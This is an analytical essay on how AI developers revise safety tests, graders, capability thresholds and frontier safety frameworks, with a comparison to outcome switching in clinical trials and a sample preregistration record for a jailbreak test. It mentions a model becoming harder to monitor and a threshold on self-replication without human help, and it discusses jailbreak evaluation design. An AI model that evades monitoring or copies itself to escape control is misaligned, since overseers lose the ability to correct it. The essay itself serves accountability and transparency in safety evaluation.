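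But the cards contain a good deal of bad news. The December card reports that GPT-5.2 invented answers about images missing from the prompt more often than GPT-5.1 did. The rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict output format, and from 34.1% to 54% when it didn't. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and lists this among the most important facts about the model. Google marks the 3.31-point decline in Gemini 3.6 Flash's tone as a regression, although it says this doesn't affect the model's overall safety.

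Lowering an old model's score makes the new one look better, so the direction of OpenAI's revisions may be another clue to its motives. In categories that readers can match across the five cards, OpenAI changed the Production Benchmarks scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 41 times, with 27 decreases and 14 increases. The average change was a decrease of about half a point, but the two largest changes, of 15.3 and 13.2 points, were increases.

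The imbalance is weak evidence of favouritism, because one revision to a test can move several models' scores at once, so the changes aren't independent. The falls could also have an innocent cause. Production Benchmarks targets existing models' weaknesses, so adding new conversations of the same kind would tend to lower those models' scores. But an employee who wanted to flatter the next model could produce the same pattern by choosing which tests to refresh. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI decided on each change and which results it had already seen, and the cards don't include that information.

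## Moving the threshold, and the laws that require changes to be declared

A developer can also move the threshold without changing the test or the score. For example, if OpenAI raised its threshold on the laboratory troubleshooting test from 36.4% to 45%, a model that scored 40% would now be below the threshold instead of above it.

The most consequential thresholds are in frontier safety frameworks, documents where a developer describes the catastrophic risks it tests for and the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. A capability threshold is the point at which stricter safeguards apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Most such thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so a developer can move one by rewording it or by changing the tests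 used to decide whether a model has reached it. It can also keep the threshold and weaken the safeguards that apply above it.

Frameworks usually have version numbers and dates, so outsiders can check whether a revision came shortly before the release of a model it affected. They can rarely do this for the tests in system cards.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) recounts that the company also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Under this promise, Anthropic would write each set of rules before it had a model that those rules might delay.

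The second version, in October 2024, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a kind of model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision also moved a threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had been a trigger for ASL-3, but it now only prompted further testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first chose didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

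The same revision stopped specifying tests in advance. Anthropic would instead argue, from whatever evidence it had, that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Under the old policy, changing a test could require changing the policy, which left a public record. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the text, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test.

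In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise about ASL-4. Anthropic disclosed the removal in the changelog, on the grounds that thresholds don't naturally come in levels, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the summary on Anthropic's policy web page mentions only the new commitment, so someone who read just that page wouldn't have known that a promise had been removed. In May 2026 the page linked to marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, but not for version 2.1.

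### The week before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The revision narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", including employees with access to systems that process the weights.

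Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 mainly addresses amateurs who want help with weapons. It argued that a jailbreak was more likely than a stolen model to give large numbers of them that help, and that few employees were capable of theft. Critics replied that stolen weights could spread widely, and that theft would matter much more once models could speed up AI research. They also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard and had lowered it just in time. Anthropic may instead have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, and they didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered.

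A late change can be honest, because a developer understands a risk better when the model is nearly finished than it did two years earlier, and it may rightly decide that a safeguard is unnecessary. But a strict standard also burdens a developer most in the days before a launch. A short period for public comment would have let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning before the change applied to a real model.

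Lovely argued that Anthropic had also abandoned its 2023 promise by releasing a model under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog lists the promise's removal under March 2025. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at will, because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. After Lovely's article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would warn of an approaching threshold, and the new policy didn't include those.

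Anthropic can also argue that the condition in its promise was never met, because it adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. In any case, it withdrew the promise before releasing the model and recorded the withdrawal. The stronger criticism is that the record was hard to find.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has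 a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong case that they are safe.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The second was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but had rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

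That choice deserves some credit, because readers can notice an open retreat more easily than an undemanding definition. But it was still a retreat, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so the disagreement is partly about how much those people should have relied on it.

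Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it later said it had achieved.

### A threshold that kept changing

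In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research was AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote on its web page that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it gave the same overall assessment but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

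A further revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress at its earlier pace. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year. Because of shortages of computing power, they would now improve by only 5 without AI tools, but the tools bring the rate back to 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not be met because the pace is the same as before. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the beginning of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a constant pace gives little reason to expect that. This aim is sensible, but the clarification also rules out one way of crossing the threshold.

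Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed.

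In the policy's own example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, and doubling the rate brings an 81-fold increase. An acceleration of 1.97 would bring about a 76-fold increase. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to mean much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2, but added that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Readers of the public version saw a firmer conclusion than the evidence supported.

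On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card covered only that model. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed only the safety documents could have missed the filing.

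Crossing this threshold requires outside review of significantly redacted Risk Reports but doesn't automatically require a pause. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Developers can do the equivalent of a bridge run for a threshold by judging the same model under the old and new wording. This needs no new tests because both judgments can use the same evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on threshold changes since the previous report, which would be a natural place to publish both verdicts.

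### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI released a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that other policies would deal with it, and reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was doing so. OpenAI published a list of changes with the new version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list didn't mention that OpenAI had narrowed its requirement to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models.

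Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies' categories aren't identical, and both decisions are defensible. But after September 2025, a worrying result on a persuasion test could count towards a threshold at Google DeepMind and not at OpenAI. Removing a risk from a framework therefore has an effect much like retiring a test, even if the developer keeps running the test and publishing its score.

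### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these practices compulsory. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other topics, how they define and assess their thresholds. Within 30 days of making a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version with "a justification for that modification". The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

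California's 30-day limit is generous. If it had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have weakened its security standard on 14 May, released Opus 4 on 22 May and explained the change as late as 13 June. Anthropic's own deadline is stricter, because it promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. The law would have added a penalty for failing to publish, but not an earlier deadline.

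New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law and largely the same framework duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline doesn't help readers of safety scores, because a revised threshold or grader isn't an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

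Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must give every new version of their framework a number, a date and a changelog that describes "how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also send each new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes a yearly reassessment and a changelog. It provides for publishing only summaries of the framework and of the reports on individual models.

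These rules may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that most people read. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from that policy, and it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. If a threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could change it without modifying the legally required framework, and California's duty to give reasons for changes might never apply.

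### Would a new grader or a retired test count?

Most of the changes that OpenAI made to its tests between 2025 and 2026 would fall outside the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's harassment test doesn't measure harm on that scale, so the company could merge it with another test, change its grading or drop it without declaring anything under the law.

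The law covers tests of biological capability, but a developer may still be able to change the grader without declaring it. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't require these summaries to name the grader or list differences from the previous model's tests. If the developer's framework specified the grader or the test, replacing the grader or retiring the test might be a material modification. But if the framework promised only rigorous testing, the developer could do either without changing the framework, so developers that write vaguer frameworks have fewer changes to declare.

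The ban on misleading statements might cover some of the remaining cases. If a developer knows that a dangerous-capability score fell entirely because of a new grader, announcing that its model has become less dangerous could well be misleading. The case is weaker if the developer only publishes the new score beside the old one, and weaker still if a footnote says that methods may differ. A developer that sincerely believes in its new grader can also rely on the good-faith exception. The ban is therefore better suited to deception than to quiet changes, many of which developers make in good faith.

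The EU Code comes closest to requiring what readers need. It requires a developer's report on each model to describe how the developer scored its evaluations and how the scores compare across versions of the model. An official who compared two successive reports could see that the grader had changed or that a test had disappeared. But the duty to include a changelog applies when a developer updates an existing report, not when it writes the first one for a new model. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

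An auditor in Illinois may also be able to find such changes in a developer's internal records. How useful this will be to readers depends on whether auditors check the tests themselves or only whether the developer followed its framework, and on how many of their findings become public.

### Whether disclosure rules reduce disclosure

Critics argue that binding rules give developers a reason to publish less. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Publishing a voluntary test result is also risky, because the developer might later have to defend its accuracy, and it can avoid that risk by never mentioning the test. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish the minimum.

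Anthropic's recent history partly fits this argument, though one company's policy isn't enough to establish what the law caused. In 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced firm commitments in its policy with what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. But the company attributes the change to competition and ambiguous thresholds, and it had begun replacing specific requirements with general ones in October 2024, before California, New York or Illinois had passed its law. The 2026 policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, which were more detailed than the law required.

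Developers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to legal penalties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Weaker disclosure laws would not remove that concern, but giving independent testers access can reduce the harm from withholding information, as it did here.

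The objection is most persuasive against penalties for breaking self-imposed promises, because a company can avoid them by promising less. It is weaker against a duty to list changes. If a developer had to state which tests, graders and thresholds differed from those in its last report, an honest list would take little work and carry little legal risk. Some developers might respond by publishing fewer tests. Lawmakers could limit this by setting a minimum that every report must contain and by treating the removal of a test as a change to declare. Regulators would also have to enforce the duty, which they have often failed to do with rules on reporting clinical trials.

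## What clinical trial registration prevents and what it misses

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that tests its own drug usually measures many things, and it can make the drug look better by choosing which results to publish. Journals and lawmakers responded by requiring researchers to register trials by recording their plans in a public database. Other researchers have since checked hundreds of published studies against those plans, which provides good evidence of what registration achieves.

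### Outcome switching in Study 329

Outcomes are what a trial measures to judge a treatment, and the primary outcome is the one researchers are meant to use to decide whether the treatment worked. Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. Researchers might drop a planned outcome, add a new one, or present a secondary outcome as the primary one.

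A well-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran it between 1994 and 1998. The 275 participants took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data according to the trial's protocol, its written plan, and concluded that the drug was neither.

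The protocol named two primary outcomes, both measured on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. They were the average fall in score and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. That 1.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, and it was smaller than the four points the protocol had set as a clinically meaningful difference. None of the other planned outcomes showed a significant benefit either.

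The 2001 article still reported significant results on four outcomes. These were its only significant results, and none of the four outcomes was in the protocol. The company's full report on the trial had compared the drugs with placebo on 28 measures. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. The chance of at least one such result grows with the number of outcomes, just as the chance of at least one successful attack on a model grows with the number of attempts. For independent outcomes, it is 1 − 0.975^8, or 18%, with eight and 51% with 28. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chances would be lower, but researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the results are still far more likely to find an apparent benefit than those who chose it beforehand.

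The four outcomes could have been picked for their results only if they were added after the researchers learned which patients had taken which drug. The company's report says that they came from an analysis plan written about two months before then. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never found it. GSK denied that the article was misleading and told them that it reflected the "honestly-held views" of the researchers who wrote it. A dated public record would have shown when the outcomes were added.

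Unlike the changes in system cards, outcome switching in a trial applies the same measure to the drug and placebo groups, so the new outcome can't create a gap by treating one group more leniently. The bias comes from choosing among results. Registration helps with this problem in AI development too, but a developer that changes the test between models still needs a bridge run.

### What registration requires

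A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Each entry lists the trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status, eligibility rules, and planned primary and secondary outcomes.

A fully specified outcome has four parts, according to *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*. Here they are for the two primary outcomes of Study 329:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
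|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Hamilton score | Hamilton score |
| How they express it for each patient | Change since the start | Responded or not |
| How they summarise each group | Average | Percentage |
| When they measure it | End of week 8 | End of week 8 |

Both outcomes use the same scale on the same day, yet a drug could succeed on one and fail on the other. A registry entry that said only "depression after eight weeks" would let researchers report either.

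Researchers should register a trial before it starts. A late entry can look cleaner than an early one because it may already include changes the researchers made during the trial. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, a study of trials from leading journals, found major changes in 20 of 31 entries made before patient recruitment, but in only 11 of 118 made afterwards. Late entries also have less time to change. An entry without revisions is therefore reassuring only if it dates from before the trial.

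Researchers can edit a registry entry at any time, for example to correct a date or add a hospital. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley et al., 2014) notes that the registry documents any change to a registered primary outcome, because it keeps the earlier versions. Most system cards don't provide this history. Readers can see what changed in the revised GPT-5.4 card only because a copy of the original survives elsewhere.

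Registration was at first easy to ignore. In 2005, a committee representing leading medical journals announced that its members would not consider unregistered trials for publication. This gave researchers a strong reason to register, since their careers depend on publishing. But the rule did not affect trials whose sponsors never tried to publish them. A US law of 2007 addressed this gap by requiring certain trials to report their results.

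### Fewer successes after 2000

Some striking evidence for registration comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

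Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as their main result, at least 48% of the later trials could have looked successful, which isn't far below the earlier 57%. This supports the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing a favourable outcome, but it doesn't show that researchers before 2000 did so.

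Because registration began for every trial at the same time, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so tougher comparisons probably weren't responsible. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish what caused the drop.

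Their tables show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, including 12 whose funding began before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those 12 can't have been on ClinicalTrials.gov from the start. Registering a trial partway through can still prevent researchers from switching the primary outcome at publication, but it can't reveal changes they had already made. The comparison is therefore better evidence about declaring a primary outcome before publication than about registering it before the first patient enrols.

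### COMPare and the journals

A registry entry exposes switched outcomes only if someone compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of supporters. This standard for reporting trials requires an article to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

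For each trial, the team used a public protocol from before the trial began or, if there wasn't one, the registry entry. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. Even so, the articles left out 19 of 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of 818 secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters:

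| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Primary outcomes correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 44% |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 71% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | 96% |

The *New England Journal* published none of the letters, yet its articles reported primary outcomes the most reliably. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but after an average of 150 days, when many readers would have finished with the original article. The *BMJ* issued the only formal correction to a trial's outcomes.

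Editors at *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers may change outcomes, but said CONSORT only calls for them to disclose the changes. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they didn't have space for every planned outcome. The team answered that the articles included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

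*Annals* also complained that registry entries are often vague or outdated, and said it relied mainly on protocols. But none of its five trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so outsiders could not repeat its checks. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

*Annals* argued more convincingly that the discrepancies it reviewed didn't change how readers should interpret the trials. Many of the omitted secondary outcomes probably have little bearing on whether a treatment works. Only 13 of the 67 trials left out a primary outcome entirely, and COMPare didn't test whether the changes favoured the treatments. The figure of 58 trials therefore counts articles that broke the reporting standard, without showing how many of them misled readers about a treatment. Even so, readers who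 don't know about a change have to trust the editors' judgment that it was harmless.

The *New England Journal* told journalists that Goldacre and colleagues had made six errors in assessing one hepatitis C trial. The team rejected all six criticisms and said that in one of them the journal had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team was judging a dispute about its own work, but it had published its assessment of every outcome, so others could check. It acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. It also added two outcomes to its own study after starting, and declared them in the paper.

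### Version histories need readers

Readers who compare an article only with the current registry entry can miss a change to the primary outcome. Suppose researchers register pain after 24 hours as their primary outcome, find no benefit, and notice that the drug seems to work after 48 hours. If they edit the entry to say 48 hours before publishing, it will match the article, and readers will have to open an earlier version to notice the change.

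For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) downloaded every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. In 393 trials (23%), researchers had changed a registered primary outcome after the trial began. The team's preliminary abstract, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, had put the figure at 33.9% of 1,747 trials. In 131 trials, researchers changed a registered primary outcome after publishing results.

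The team then read the articles from a random sample of 292 trials. In 161 (55%), a primary outcome had changed, either within the registry or between the registry and the article. In 41, the latest registry entry matched the article, so the change was visible only in the version history. Two of the 161 articles mentioned that an outcome had changed.

Many of these changes were small. The 55% includes trials where researchers only added or removed detail, such as who recorded a patient's seizures. In 23% of the sample, researchers made a major change, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. The changes were also hard to judge. When two reviewers compared articles with registry entries, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.46 before they discussed their differences.

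The number of edits is also a poor measure of misconduct. Some 47% of companies' trials had changes within the registry, compared with 14% of other trials. Holst and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect greater transparency, but they didn't have the data to tell how much of it came from selective reporting. A rule that punished every edit would encourage researchers to leave inaccurate entries alone.

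Version histories would be more useful if registries marked major changes automatically, as Holst and colleagues propose, or if journals employed people to check them. Otherwise the evidence of a switch can stay public for years without anyone noticing it. Outsiders checking a developer's safety tests would need similar help, because even with a record that nobody can secretly alter, readers won't learn of changes unless someone compares the versions.

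Researchers can declare changes to a registered outcome, but they seldom do. In a sample of early COVID-19 trials, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that researchers had changed the registered primary outcome in 19 of 87 entries and justified 8 of the changes in print. A larger comparison, *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, found such changes in 104 of 212 trials, with a justification in 16. Both rates are low, but well above the 2 in 161 from Germany. The pandemic gave researchers clear reasons to revise their plans, which may have made the changes easier to admit.

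### Vague entries

A registered plan constrains researchers only as far as it is specific. Suppose a registry entry gives the primary outcome as "improvement in depression", and the trial uses three rating scales at four dates. For each combination, the researchers can report either the average change or the share of patients who responded. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible results, and the researchers could publish the best one without switching outcomes, because all of them match the entry.

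*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 registered cohort studies, which compare people who happened to receive different treatments instead of assigning treatments at random. Researchers had registered every study within a month of its start, but only 30 entries (24%) fully specified the primary outcomes. Sixty studies (48%) switched outcomes, and only two of those explained why. Selective reporting could be more common than this, because switching is harder to detect when the registry entry is vague.

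In 57 of the studies, the researchers did more than omit an outcome, so it was possible to see which results the switch favoured. In 44 of them (77%), the switch promoted a significant result or demoted one that wasn't significant. This suggests selective reporting but doesn't prove it, because researchers who honestly move to a more sensitive measure will also tend to find more significant results. One of the two German articles that mentioned a change gave greater sensitivity as the reason.

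Counting changes without regard to their type can create the opposite problem. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials, but the most common change was a clearer or more specific definition of an outcome, and some of those changes may have improved the plan. The study rated changes to primary outcomes as high-impact in 26 trials (48%). Critics who treat clarifications as outcome switching give researchers a reason to keep their entries vague.

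Even a precise outcome can leave room for judgment. The protocol for Study 329 didn't specify which system researchers should use to classify side effects. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that a reanalysis found the company had classed some events under terms such as "mood lability" rather than the more serious "suicidality". Choosing milder terms has the same effect as changing the rubric of an AI safety test. Registering "side effects" as an outcome wouldn't have prevented this unless the entry also included the rules for classifying them.

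Le Noury and colleagues had to choose their own classification long after the trial ended and had the original case records for only 34% of participants, so their conclusion about harm also depends partly on their judgment. They acknowledged that doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together, and they made the data available for others to analyse.

Registering a plan in several places can also let researchers choose which version to follow. For one trial, the COMPare team found that two registries and a protocol from the same period listed three different sets of planned outcomes. A registration system needs one version of each plan that everyone treats as authoritative.

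### Who enforces the rules

The journals' 2005 rule worked best where compliance was easiest to check. An editor can see in a minute whether a trial has a registry entry, and Goldacre and colleagues found that these entries are now almost always available. Checking whether an article follows its entry takes hours, and journals have less reason to do it because it may expose their own mistakes. *JAMA* told the COMPare team that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who run the registries.

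The 2007 US law sets penalties for missing results, but not for switched outcomes in journal articles. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, the law effectively applies to all the trials it covers only for results due after January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law but doesn't publicly track compliance, so the institute runs its own tracker, which lists overdue trials and estimates the fines the government could have imposed.

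The FDA usually begins with warnings. If it sends a formal notice of noncompliance, the sponsor has 30 days to submit the missing results before it risks fines of more than $10,000 a day. The agency sent its first such notice in April 2021, more than three years after the law took full effect. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October 2026. A warning that gets the results published can be enough, since a fine would then add nothing for patients. But a sponsor that expects a warning before any fine risks little by waiting for it.

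Study 329 led to much larger penalties, though not under the reporting law. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a broad set of federal charges, including unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article.

None of this corrected the article. The journal first attached a warning to it in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer hadn't shown that a journal article was a consumer product. In April, 25 years after publishing the article, the journal was still reviewing it.

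## Registering an AI safety evaluation before the results are known

A developer can register a safety test much as medical researchers register a trial, by filing a dated plan before it knows the results. The plan can be more exact than a trial's because the developer can attach the prompts, the grader's instructions and the scoring code. If these files have to stay secret, the developer can leave them with a government institute or publish a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change.

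### What the record has to fix

The record has to identify the model. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may not have chosen one when testing begins. If it hasn't, it can register a rule, such as testing whichever checkpoint it releases. The record also has to specify the version of the test, the conditions, the grader's version and instructions, and how to handle runs that crash.

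The denominator needs the same care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur also warns against counting every message from a human attacker as a separate trial, since an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last answer has run only one.

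The decision rule sets out which results will lead to which conclusions. It should include the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect, because a small test will often show "no significant change" even when the model's behavior has changed. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the chance is 23%.

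Here is a complete record for an invented jailbreak test, which compares a company's new model, B, with its current one, A:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, filed 2 March, before anyone has run this test on Model B |
| Question | Does B resist jailbreaks better than A? |
| Models | B: the checkpoint that the company releases. If it changes the checkpoint before launch, it repeats the test. A: the version on sale on 2 March |
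| Test | Jailbreak set 4.1, with 4,000 prompts that staff chose without seeing either model's answers |
| Conditions | No system prompt, tools or outer safeguards; highest reasoning effort; one attempt per prompt |
| Grader | Language model G, version of 15 January, with the instructions in file 12. Two people also label 300 responses from each model |
| Denominator | Prompts. One unsafe response is one failure |
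| Exclusions | None. Staff repeat a crashed run once, and a second crash counts as a failure |
| Decision rule | Call B more (or less) resistant only if the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates excludes zero. Otherwise report "no difference shown" |
| Detectable difference | If A fails on 5% of prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.7% |
| Other runs | The company lists every other run of this test on any checkpoint of B |
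| Deviations | The company dates and explains each change, states which results it had seen, and publishes results under both the old and the new version |
| Publication | On launch day, whatever the result |

### Reading an amended record

Suppose the company later files version 2, which differs in two lines:

| Line | Version 1 | Version 2 | Date of change | Results already seen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
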